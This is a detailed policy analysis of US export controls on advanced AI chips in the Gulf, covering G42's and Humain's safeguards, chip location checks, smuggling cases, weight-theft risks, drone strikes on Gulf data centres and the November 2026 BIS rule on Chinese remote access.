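Until July 2026, BIS could punish G42 for breaking its licence conditions or refuse it further licences. BIS has since exempted the company from licensing until April 2027, without adding any security conditions to the list of approved bodies. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argued in July that this removed the limits on China's remote access to data centres in the UAE, because BIS had set those limits through licences that no longer apply. The EAR lend this argument some support, because they generally free a buyer from licence conditions once the same goods can go to it without a licence. The exemption may therefore have ended the conditions on chips that G42 already owned, as well as on new ones.

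G42 still needs a licence to pass chips to an unapproved company, and the controls on military and weapons uses still apply.

G42 said in July that it remained committed to "maintaining rigorous safeguards". It has an incentive to do so, because BIS considers a company's compliance record when deciding whether to approve it, and G42 may need a new approval by April. This incentive would weaken if G42 became an American company and BIS removed the expiry date.

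G42 also has obligations under its agreement with Microsoft. In April 2024, the companies announced a $1.5 billion partnership and an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The UAE Embassy says the assurance agreement is part of the partnership between the two companies, and that they developed it in close consultation with the UAE and US governments. According to the embassy, it sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

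The agreement gave Microsoft a contractual interest in how G42 behaves. It covers more than keeping chips from the wrong buyers, and it could outlast a change in the export rules. But the embassy's summary does not mention inspections or penalties, or explain whether the standards apply to G42 data centres that Microsoft does not use. Microsoft is also an investor in G42, so it could lose money by exposing a serious breach.

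### The February 2026 framework

On 23 February 2026, G42 announced plans to build an "assurance compute framework" on top of the RTE. The RTE's controls are meant to prevent improper use, and the new framework would give outsiders evidence that those controls work. G42 hopes that other countries in Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, will copy the framework.

The framework's main feature is a "common operating picture", a military term for a shared, up-to-date view of a situation. G42's version would show where each advanced American chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorised. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee the next day that G42 was setting up "a pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis", according to Combs in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. Helberg said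 it would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users.

G42 described the tracking as "token-level". Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies already count them for billing. G42 did not explain how its system would work. A common way to detect tampering with a log is to give each entry a code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone later deletes or changes an entry, the codes no longer match.

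A log like this would make it hard for G42 to hide a suspicious job after recording it, but it would not prove that G42 had recorded every job. A count of tokens also would not show what they were used for, since a missile designer and an advertising agency could use the same number. Helberg's claim that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" therefore goes well beyond what G42 has described.

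Accounts of the framework's progress also differ. In November 2025, G42 said its chip licence built on a common operating picture that the two countries had developed together, although it may have used the phrase loosely. Three months later, it said only that it intended to create one. After the March meeting, the State Department said G42 and its "U.S. partners" were "exploring" the idea. The embassy, on a page that also covers the July rule, says G42 is piloting the system but describes the tracking of every token as if it were already happening. Most likely, the system is being piloted and has not been fully deployed.

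It is also unclear who can see the information. Helberg spoke of American policymakers, but "U.S. partners" could mean companies such as Microsoft.

*Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper by consultants at Alvarez & Marsal, treats the framework as proven and credits it with two AI models, Jais 2 and Med42. However, Med42 was released in October 2023 and Jais 2 in December 2025, both before G42 announced the framework. The consultants disclose that they helped design the RTE while working for another firm.

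### Humain's conditions and the Saudi university example

Humain has published less about its security than G42. When the Commerce Department approved chip exports to Humain in November 2025, the company's chief executive, Tareq Amin, welcomed the "full export control approvals" without mentioning conditions, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. Just Security reports that Humain received at least some of the chips that December. Humain has no exemption from licensing, so BIS can enforce the conditions on its licences and refuse future ones if the company breaks them.

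A supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) is the best public example of what BIS may require in Saudi Arabia. The part of the machine that uses AI chips ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026. Alvarez & Marsal monitors the machine as a "third-party security consultant" approved by the Commerce Department. The firm says KAUST based its controls directly on its BIS licence conditions. A KAUST committee had evaluated computing projects since 2009, and the university expanded its role to include screening how researchers would use the chips and controlling the AI models they trained.

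An outside consultant with access to the building can check far more than a journalist can. But Alvarez & Marsal sells the service it wants the government to make standard in large AI projects, and it acknowledges that the conflict-of-interest rules are still unsettled. KAUST is also an easier case than Humain, because a university can review named researchers and their projects one by one, while a commercial cloud company may have thousands of customers whose work changes from week to week.

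The consultants estimate that setting up a full system of this kind takes a large new AI project 12 to 36 months and costs up to 9% of the project's total. They consider the shortage of qualified staff the most serious one. In the UAE, BIS has 30 days to decide on a request to join the list of approved bodies, so a new company could be approved long before it had comparable controls.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Required or voluntary |
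|---|---|---|
| G42's RTE | Operating, according to the State Department | Linked to G42's licences before July 2026; not a condition of the July rule |
| Common operating picture | A pilot, according to the UAE Embassy | Voluntary |
| Cryptographic tracking | Planned in February; part of the pilot, according to the embassy | Voluntary |
| Location checks at G42 | Planned in February; operation unconfirmed | Voluntary |
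| Microsoft-G42 agreement | Announced in April 2024; full terms not in the embassy's summary | Binding, according to the embassy |
| Humain's security and reports | Conditions imposed in November 2025; details not public | Required by licence |
| KAUST's controls | Operating, according to its consultants | Required by licence |

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

Inspectors need a way to check an operator's report that a chip is still in Abu Dhabi. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS suggested timing the chip's reply to a signal. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the sender.

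Suppose a trusted server in Abu Dhabi sends a random number to a chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and returns it, and the server receives the reply 2 milliseconds after sending the number. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The signal had to go there and back, so the chip can be no further away than:

200 km × 2 ÷ 2 = 200 km

The true distance is probably shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines and the chip takes time to sign the number. A radio signal travels about 50% faster than one in fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow for 300 km, which still rules out Riyadh and all of China. The nearest part of China is about 2,400 km from Abu Dhabi, and a reply from there would take at least 24 milliseconds by fibre.

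A slow reply proves much less. If network congestion delayed the Abu Dhabi chip's reply to 30 milliseconds, timing alone could not rule out that the chip was in China. An inspector can repeat the test and use the fastest reply to reduce this problem, and can run it from several servers in known places to narrow down the location. The method also fails if someone can copy the secret key, because another computer in Abu Dhabi could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

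Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Installation is optional, so the software can help companies that want to keep track of their chips, but a smuggler would not install it. G42 included location checks in its February plans without specifying a method or accuracy level. Some members of Congress want to make location checks compulsory.

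### Removing chips from a data centre

The measures protect best against someone physically removing chips. A thief would have to get heavy equipment past guards and screened staff, and inspectors could compare the remaining chips with a list of serial numbers. A location check would raise an alarm if a chip stopped replying.

Chips also stop replying when they break. If 5% of G42's 35,000 approved chips failed in a year, an inspector would need to see the 1,750 broken chips to know that nobody had sold them. Timing checks could also miss a sale within the UAE. Dubai is less than 200 km from Abu Dhabi, so a chip that G42 transferred to an unapproved company in Dubai could still pass the test in the example.

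Most smuggling may happen outside companies with good security. The larger known cases involved resellers and false paperwork, and the servers went missing before they reached a guarded data centre.

### Hidden customers

A remote user can use chips without moving them. For example, a start-up in Dubai could pass G42's screening, rent 1,000 chips and then sell computing time to a Chinese company, while G42 would have a lawful customer on record. Alvarez & Marsal calls this "vicarious use" and says it is difficult to observe as it happens.

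G42's monitoring would help most if the hidden user trained a large model, because training keeps many closely connected chips busy for weeks. Running a finished model is harder to notice because the user can divide the work among several accounts, each of which may look like an ordinary chatbot business.

G42 could learn more about how customers use the chips by reading their inputs and outputs. But Alvarez & Marsal points out that this conflicts with customer confidentiality and with Gulf laws on where data must stay. Government clients who chose the RTE to protect their data would have particular reason to object. Alvarez & Marsal, which sells checks on how chips are used, concludes that the problem is "only partially solved".

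Screening customers and requiring them to name their own users makes deception harder, though a hidden customer could still get through. These measures also give investigators documents to compare with payments and network records.

### Theft of AI model weights

Someone who copies a model's weights, the settings it learned in training, can run the model without paying the high cost of training it. If OpenAI runs its leading models at Stargate UAE, it will have to put copies of their weights in Abu Dhabi.

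Weights are much easier to move than chips. A model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and fits on a small portable drive. Over a connection of 10 billion bits per second, copying it would take:

8 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

An operator can slow the theft by limiting outgoing traffic. At 10 million bits per second, it would take more than nine days, giving security staff a better chance to notice. A service that mainly answers written questions could still work under such a limit, because text takes up little space.

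The RTE's encryption, staff screening and separate networks make theft harder. G42's ban on Chinese nationals working at its data centres is a crude safeguard, since China could recruit an employee of any nationality. Another option is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted while working on it, so that the data centre's staff cannot read it. This would protect OpenAI's weights from a dishonest G42 employee, but it would also make it harder for G42 to see what a customer was doing, which could make hidden use harder to detect.

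A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. The model's owner has to watch who asks questions, how often and for what purpose, because guards and location checks do not prevent distillation. Alvarez & Marsal lists protecting weights among the field's unsolved problems.

Just Security argues that the July rule increased the danger by reducing the US government's visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. The effect probably depends on who runs the model. An American company has strong reasons to protect its model weights wherever it operates, but American officials have lost a way to make the host improve its security.

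### The operators' replies and what outsiders can check

G42 answers its critics mainly by describing its safeguards. In October 2025, after the first round of licences for the UAE left it out, a spokesperson told Semafor that its measures would "meet and exceed license conditions" and provide "verifiable assurance" against diversion. Talal Al Kaissi, who heads Core42, said in February that G42 planned to build compliance and "continuous transparency" into the system. In July, after the new export rule drew criticism, he said he expected the UAE's new status to improve security and disputed "inaccurate" commentary about it (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

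His argument is somewhat persuasive if G42 voluntarily shows American officials more than a licence would have required. A live view of the chips could reveal a problem months before a written report would. But G42 could stop sharing this extra information without breaking export law, and officials would then have to rely on inspections, intelligence and the threat of removing the company from the list.

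People outside the two governments can check only a few of the claims. Satellite images show whether construction is continuing, and international rankings give some idea of a supercomputer's performance. Neither shows whether G42 turned away a suspicious customer or kept complete logs, so its "verifiable" assurance can be checked mainly by the officials and partners it lets in.

It would help if the US government published its requirements for G42 and Humain, as the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends. It could do so without revealing details attackers could use, such as camera positions or network designs. Outsiders would learn more from figures on inspections, rejected customers and missing chips than from another description of the system.

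### War damage to Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain with a nearby explosion. Locked doors and encryption offered no protection against the strikes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, considers them the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, meaning one of the few companies with vast worldwide networks of data centres.

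AWS divides its UAE operations into three "availability zones", which are separate sites or groups of sites. If a fire or power cut stops one zone, customers can continue in another. The March attack disabled two of the three at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard backup plans failed because they assume a local failure. The buildings had structural, fire and water damage. AWS told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move their work out of the Middle East.

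The disruption lasted for months:

- On 23 March, Amazon said that drone activity had again disrupted its services in Bahrain, as Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*, reported.
- At the end of April, AWS expected repairs in the UAE to take several more months. It listed 37 services there as disrupted and had suspended billing, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*.
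- In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again, Just Security reports. Iran said it had targeted Amazon's central data infrastructure there and claimed to have destroyed it with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).
- In September, AWS was still unable to restore its Bahrain facility and one of its UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

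The September announcement is consistent with very severe damage in Bahrain, but it does not confirm Iran's account of the cause. Iran had also threatened Stargate UAE, where satellite images suggested in July that construction was continuing.

The attacks have changed the economics of building in the Gulf. Just Security modelled a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn a lower return than one in the United States. Insurance at that rate would cost the $30 billion Stargate UAE $150 million a year.

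An attack can also weaken the controls on chips. Firefighters and repair crews may need to enter secure areas, and staff may have to move surviving servers in a hurry. Burned chips and stolen chips would both stop replying to location checks, so inspectors would have to search the wreckage for serial numbers. The UAE's plan to spread its AI data centres over several sites would limit the damage from any one attack. But if companies kept copies of the same model at each site, thieves would have more places to steal its weights from.

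## Smuggling, rented computing and the November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that cannot legally buy advanced AI chips can still obtain them through smugglers or front companies, or it can rent chips in a data centre abroad. Smuggling has been illegal since BIS first restricted AI chips in 2022. Renting was generally legal until 19 November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

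The best-documented examples of both come from the United States and Southeast Asia. Evidence about the Gulf is much thinner.

### Evidence of smuggling

Smugglers usually start with a purchase that looks legal. A company in a country with easier access orders servers, names itself or a friendly data centre as the end user, and sends them on. Other smugglers ship directly from the United States under false descriptions. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

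Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate rests on press reports, online advertisements and scattered court cases.

An unnamed source told Reuters in January 2025 that organised smugglers were sending AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. Dubai's ports, free zones and resellers make the claim about the UAE plausible, but the source gave no quantities, companies or dates. The claim does not show that G42, Humain or any other large Gulf operator has lost chips.

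The lack of a large public case in the Gulf is not very reassuring either, because until recently the region had only a few thousand advanced chips, too few to be a good guide to what will happen with several hundred thousand.

### Megaspeed and what investigators look for

The most prominent case involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. Naharnet's *Trump administration to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) reports that the company is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of US export controls. It also supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia.

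If Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China without a licence, it broke the law. If it kept the chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies, it probably broke no law, because US rules allowed this at the time. Sellers would also have needed a licence to supply the company, even in Singapore, if its ultimate parent were in China.

An investigator would therefore start with who owns the company and who paid for the servers. The next step is to compare the number of chips that suppliers shipped with the number in the data centres, preferably by serial number. The electricity supply provides a rough check on both. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia products. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, that would be about 40,000 chips:

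40,000 × 2 to 3.1 kW = 80 to 124 MW

If the company's data centres could draw only 50 MW, many of the chips would have to be switched off, in storage or somewhere else. An investigator could not determine which from this calculation, and new chips often go unused for months until a building is ready.

The facts of the case are in dispute. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips. In November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. A headline alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* alleged that those ties had enabled more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China.

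Nvidia's board reinstated Huang less than two weeks after he resigned. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he said he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, as Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), but that does not settle what Megaspeed or its customers did.

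The same questions about Megaspeed, which is not a Gulf company, would apply to a fast-growing cloud company in Dubai or Riyadh. Investigators could start more easily in Riyadh, because a licence application there already states the quantity, end user and intended use.

### Why renting was legal

The EAR control exports, and BIS did not regard renting out a computer as an export. BIS reached this conclusion about cloud computing in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A remote customer sends in data and receives results, but the chip does not move. BIS generally required no license as long as the customer could not download controlled software or technology.

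This made little difference when cloud customers mostly rented storage and ordinary processors, but it mattered much more once a company could train a leading AI model on rented chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They used the data on them to train AI models on about 300 rented servers containing Nvidia chips. A Chinese company could train a model this way and take it home without ever owning a restricted chip.

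American officials can press the operator of rented chips to cut a customer off, but they have no such leverage over a smuggled chip in Shenzhen. For the customer, renting provides much the same computing power as smuggling, without the smuggler's mark-up or the trouble of finding spare parts.

The AI Diffusion Rule had addressed part of the problem by controlling model weights. Cloud companies had to consider whether they might be helping a customer export a controlled model illegally. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised them to ask about the customer's plans and apply for a licence if necessary. After BIS abandoned the rule, only narrower controls remained, such as those on AI training for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

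### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the new rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. It is an "interim final rule", so companies must already comply while BIS collects comments, until 19 January 2027, and considers changes. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" for the same chips, because a presidential order has changed the government's terminology.

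BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau still has to interpret the rule, process the applications and catch violators.

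The main control is in a new section of the EAR, 744.24. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company from Macau or a D:5 country. A company counts if its own headquarters or those of its ultimate parent are there. Access can be direct or indirect, so a data centre cannot avoid the control by renting to a middleman. Because the control depends on where the customer has its headquarters, the data centre can be in Abu Dhabi or Amsterdam. The summary in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead places the affected data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

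BIS requires a licence for these rentals rather than banning them. Officials will consider each application individually, with no stated presumption for or against approval. The requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS argues that these do not pose the same threat to national security.

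Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out several details that affect how the control works:

- **Threshold.** "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total.
- **Linked data centres.** BIS adds together the computing power at sites that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- **Products covered.** The control applies to both classes of AI chip, to computers containing them, and to related software and technology.
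- **Foreign-made servers.** The EAR normally ignore small amounts of controlled American content in foreign products. That allowance is not available here, so a company cannot escape the control by building American chips into a server made elsewhere.

A separate clause protects certain shipments that were already on their way, for 30 days and on conditions.

### Later changes and existing customers

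A data centre may have no Chinese customers when its chips arrive and then sign one a year later. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, so the chips can need a licence without being moved. The data centre's owner or operator must obtain the licence before providing computing access above the threshold, even if they played no part in the original sale.

This approach lets BIS regulate rentals without treating every use of a foreign computer as an export. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the bureau's earlier position without entirely overturning it. A data centre can still rent a small number of chips to a Chinese company, and the rule does not cover data centres that use no hardware subject to the EAR.

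Data centres that already had large Chinese customers when the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new American chips. BIS may have chosen this threat because an operator that continues an old contract has not obviously exported or transferred anything.

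Morrison Foerster warns that BIS also made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably dispute those assertions. But an operator now applying for a licence has to tell BIS about business that BIS may say was already unlawful. Some may prefer to end the contracts before February.

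### How many chips reach the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 95 servers of eight chips each. For the newer GB300, with a TPP of about 60,000, the figure is much lower:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

The control applies above 12 million, so the 201st chip would trigger it. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so three full racks, or 216 chips, would exceed the threshold. They would need 430 to 670 kW of power, while the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus has a capacity of 200 MW.

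A Chinese start-up can rent a cluster just below the threshold to adapt an existing model or run a modest service, but the cluster would be far too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule controlled models. The provider would need a licence long before a cluster approached the size used for the largest training runs.

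It is less clear how an operator should count several customers. Suppose a data centre rents 150 GB300s to a company from Shanghai and 100 to an unrelated company from Shenzhen. Each customer is below the threshold, but together they rent 15 million TPP. BIS's introduction refers to providing computing power to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate threshold for "companies". The firm also advises operators with several sites to consider separating these customers from others. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator would add the customers' computing power together.

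TPP also measures speed, not the amount of work done. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 2,000 for a single day exceeds it, even though the first has used more than 100 times as much computing. Counting hours of use would be fairer but harder for officials to check. The number of chips available to a customer appears in the contract and can be compared with the data centre's inventory.

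### Saudi Arabia and the smaller Gulf states

The November rule restores the written licence requirement for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not in the most favoured groups. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are in D:4, so exporters need licences to send them AI chips.

This changes little in practice, because BIS was already enforcing the requirement for these countries, as it confirmed in the July Federal Register notice. But the requirement has a firmer legal basis, because the text of the regulations now largely matches what BIS enforces. An exporter shipping H100s to Portugal no longer depends on BIS's promise not to enforce a licence requirement, and one shipping them to Riyadh can no longer argue that its licence requirement comes from a rule BIS has disowned.

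BIS also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. The repeal removed the national caps, which were already not being applied, from the law. According to Morrison Foerster, two parts of the rule remain: a licence exception for manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, which keeps Taiwanese-made chips in the Gulf subject to American export controls.

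Section 744.24 only partly fills the gap left by the repeal of the control on exporting model weights. If a Chinese company trains a model on 700 rented H100s in Riyadh, the data centre does not need a licence under the new section. But a model trained on so few chips would have been well below the old control's 10²⁶ limit, so the repeal matters more for stolen American models than for models that small customers train themselves.

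The rule created new destination-based requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. BIS had no need to add any Gulf states, because five of the six Gulf states were already under a licence requirement and it had made separate arrangements for the UAE. Their absence from the list therefore does not imply a favourable judgement.

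American companies have an advantage in the five newly restricted countries that they lack in most of the Gulf. Exporters do not need a destination licence to supply US-headquartered companies in those five countries, provided they meet reporting requirements. BIS did not describe a similar exemption for D:4. Amazon could therefore receive chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but its supplier would still need one for Riyadh. This difference follows from Saudi Arabia's place in D:4 and is hard to justify on the evidence of known smuggling cases alone.

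| Destination of the chips | Licence because of destination | Licence if the data centre gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | Yes, including for American companies | Yes |
| UAE, body approved for chips | No | Yes |
| UAE, other buyers | Yes under the July rule; the November summary mentions no change | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for American companies if the exporter meets reporting requirements | Yes |
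| Portugal and other ordinary A:5 members | No | Yes |

For Humain, the new control overlaps with conditions that BIS can already attach to its licences. BIS could forbid Humain to serve any Chinese customer. The new threshold does not entitle Humain to rent out 200 GB300s if its licence forbids that. Section 744.24 matters more where a data centre has older chips that are not covered by such a condition, or where chips change hands after delivery.

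### G42 and the American cloud companies in the UAE

BIS put the remote-access control in Part 744 of the EAR and applied it to data centres "wherever located". The July exemption for approved bodies does not override Part 744, so G42, Core42, Microsoft and the other approved bodies still need a licence before they use American AI chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

BIS did not specifically say that the new control applies to G42, but its summary of the control mentions an exception for recommender systems and none for approved recipients. The exemption for American companies in Malaysia and the four other newly restricted countries concerns the destination requirement, so it does not exempt Microsoft from this control either. The control would still apply to G42 if it became an American company by April 2027.

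The November rule partly addresses Just Security's criticism that the July exemption had removed the limits on Chinese remote access in the UAE. The regulations now contain a limit, so BIS does not have to write one into each licence. This limit is narrower than the conditions BIS could have set, because it allows smaller rentals and adds no standards for physical security. The checks on customers are broader, as BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer.

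To keep a shipment to G42 within the July exemption, an exporter must check that G42 will receive the chips and that no unapproved company will be an end user. It must now also ask about the customers that will rent computing power from G42. If it knows that they include Chinese companies with more than 200 GB300s, it needs a licence even though G42 is approved.

After delivery, G42 has to monitor this itself. If it held 35,000 GB300s, renting 0.6% of them to Chinese companies would reach the threshold. Even a Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese bank or construction company counts, because its ultimate parent is in China, a D:5 country. The operator of a large campus could easily acquire several such customers without targeting the Chinese market.

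Dividing the chips among buildings may not help, because G42's plan to spread AI capacity over several sites could produce linked data centres if the sites share work and copy data to one another. Cloud companies that connect sites in the UAE to sites abroad face the same question. Customers usually want such links because they keep a service running when one building fails, as the war showed. An operator can protect itself by putting Chinese customers on separate systems, but those customers then lose some of their protection against outages.

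It is less clear whether exports of class "a" chips to unapproved buyers in the UAE still need a licence. In July BIS kept that requirement in place by continuing to enforce the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which it has now repealed. Restoring the D:4 requirement does not by itself replace it, because the UAE is no longer in D:4. BIS described the five new countries as an addition to "current license requirements", which suggests that it intended to keep the UAE's. Until an exporter has confirmed this in the amended section 742.6, it should assume that it needs a licence to ship H100s to an unapproved company there.

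BIS also warned that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a downgrade in their export status. The UAE could lose its place in A:5 if US officials concluded that its authorities were ignoring illegal rentals. Saudi Arabia has less status to lose, but BIS could slow or refuse its licences without changing any rule.

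### Hidden owners and limited staff

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as an important step. Enforcing the rule will be harder than closing the gap in the law, because BIS must now find out who uses computers in thousands of data centres, most of them outside the United States.

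BIS wants to increase its overseas enforcement officials from 25 to 65, but even 65 could inspect only a small share of the world's data centres. Inspections are easier in the Gulf than in many regions because BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and a few operators hold most of the advanced chips. The officer can confirm on a visit that the chips are present, but needs contracts, payment records and usage logs to establish who is using them, and may have to trace a chain of companies through several countries.

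Suppose a Chinese AI company sets up a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns a start-up headquartered in Abu Dhabi. On paper, neither the start-up nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. If the people who run the business are still in Beijing, officials might argue that its real headquarters are there, but they would have to prove it with evidence such as where directors meet and who approves spending. The due diligence requirement covers indirect control, which should prompt G42 to ask about these facts. The licence requirement, however, depends on where a firm and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so a Chinese shareholder with 20% of a genuinely Emirati firm would not trigger it.

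A simpler method is to buy computing time from an independent customer of G42, such as a Dubai start-up. The rule covers indirect access, so the start-up would break the law if it knowingly provided that access without a licence. G42 might be innocent if it had asked reasonable questions and been convincingly lied to, but it could not safely ignore warning signs.

A Chinese company could also stay below the threshold at many unconnected data centres. With 757 H100s at each of 66 sites, it would have nearly 50,000, as many as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because the chips training a model have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Running finished models is much easier to divide among sites. The threshold is therefore likely to hinder Chinese companies' training abroad more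 than their use of models they already have.

The recommender exception creates another problem because the chips that rank videos can also train language models. An operator that does not read its customers' data may have to rely on what they say they are doing. Monitoring for large training runs would not be enough to distinguish the two uses, because companies also train recommenders.

The control is still useful despite these weaknesses. Suppliers now need a licence for large, open rentals to well-known Chinese technology companies, which were legal and convenient before November. A public company or a state-backed group such as G42 has a lot to lose by renting without one. Chinese companies that turn to secret arrangements will probably pay more, get less reliable service and have to use smaller clusters. BIS could be more likely to catch them if it required operators everywhere to report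 large customers, as it planned in 2024 to do for validated data centres.

### Selling chips directly to China

The administration has restricted rentals to Chinese companies in the same year that it has allowed large chip sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, applicants must show that American customers will still have enough supply, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

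In November 2026, press reports put the number of AI chips that the United States had approved for China over six months at nearly 900,000. An approval is not a delivery, and the chips may have been of several types. If all of them were H200s, which have the same TPP as the H100, their total would be:

900,000 × 15,832 ≈ 14.2 billion

That is almost 1,200 times the amount at which a rental requires a licence, and nearly seven times the 2.1 billion TPP that the Commerce Department approved for Humain a year earlier. In number of chips, it is more than six times the median estimate of how many were smuggled into China in 2024.

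Critics can fairly ask what the rental rule protects. If BIS is worried that Chinese companies will use American computing power for weapons or cyberattacks, a chip in China is more dangerous than the same chip in Abu Dhabi. American officials can visit G42's buildings and threaten its future supply. They have little chance of inspecting a private data centre in Shenzhen, where the operator has to obey Chinese law. Moolenaar said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", but the export figures suggest that China can buy many slightly older ones.

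The administration replies that both policies put Chinese access under American licences. BIS calls the rental rule "a logical extension of existing controls" and says it brings protections for remote access closer to those for physical shipments, so that companies cannot use a third country to get around them. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, he said that the chips would go to approved customers, that the United States would receive 25% of the revenue, and that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were not part of the deal. Supporters add that Chinese companies that depend on American chips will buy fewer from Huawei.

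This makes sense for individual chips. A Chinese company can apply to buy an H200, but it cannot use that policy to obtain a GB300, which has almost four times the total processing performance. Before November it could rent GB300s in Malaysia without US approval. The new rule lets US officials decide whether it may do so and on what terms.

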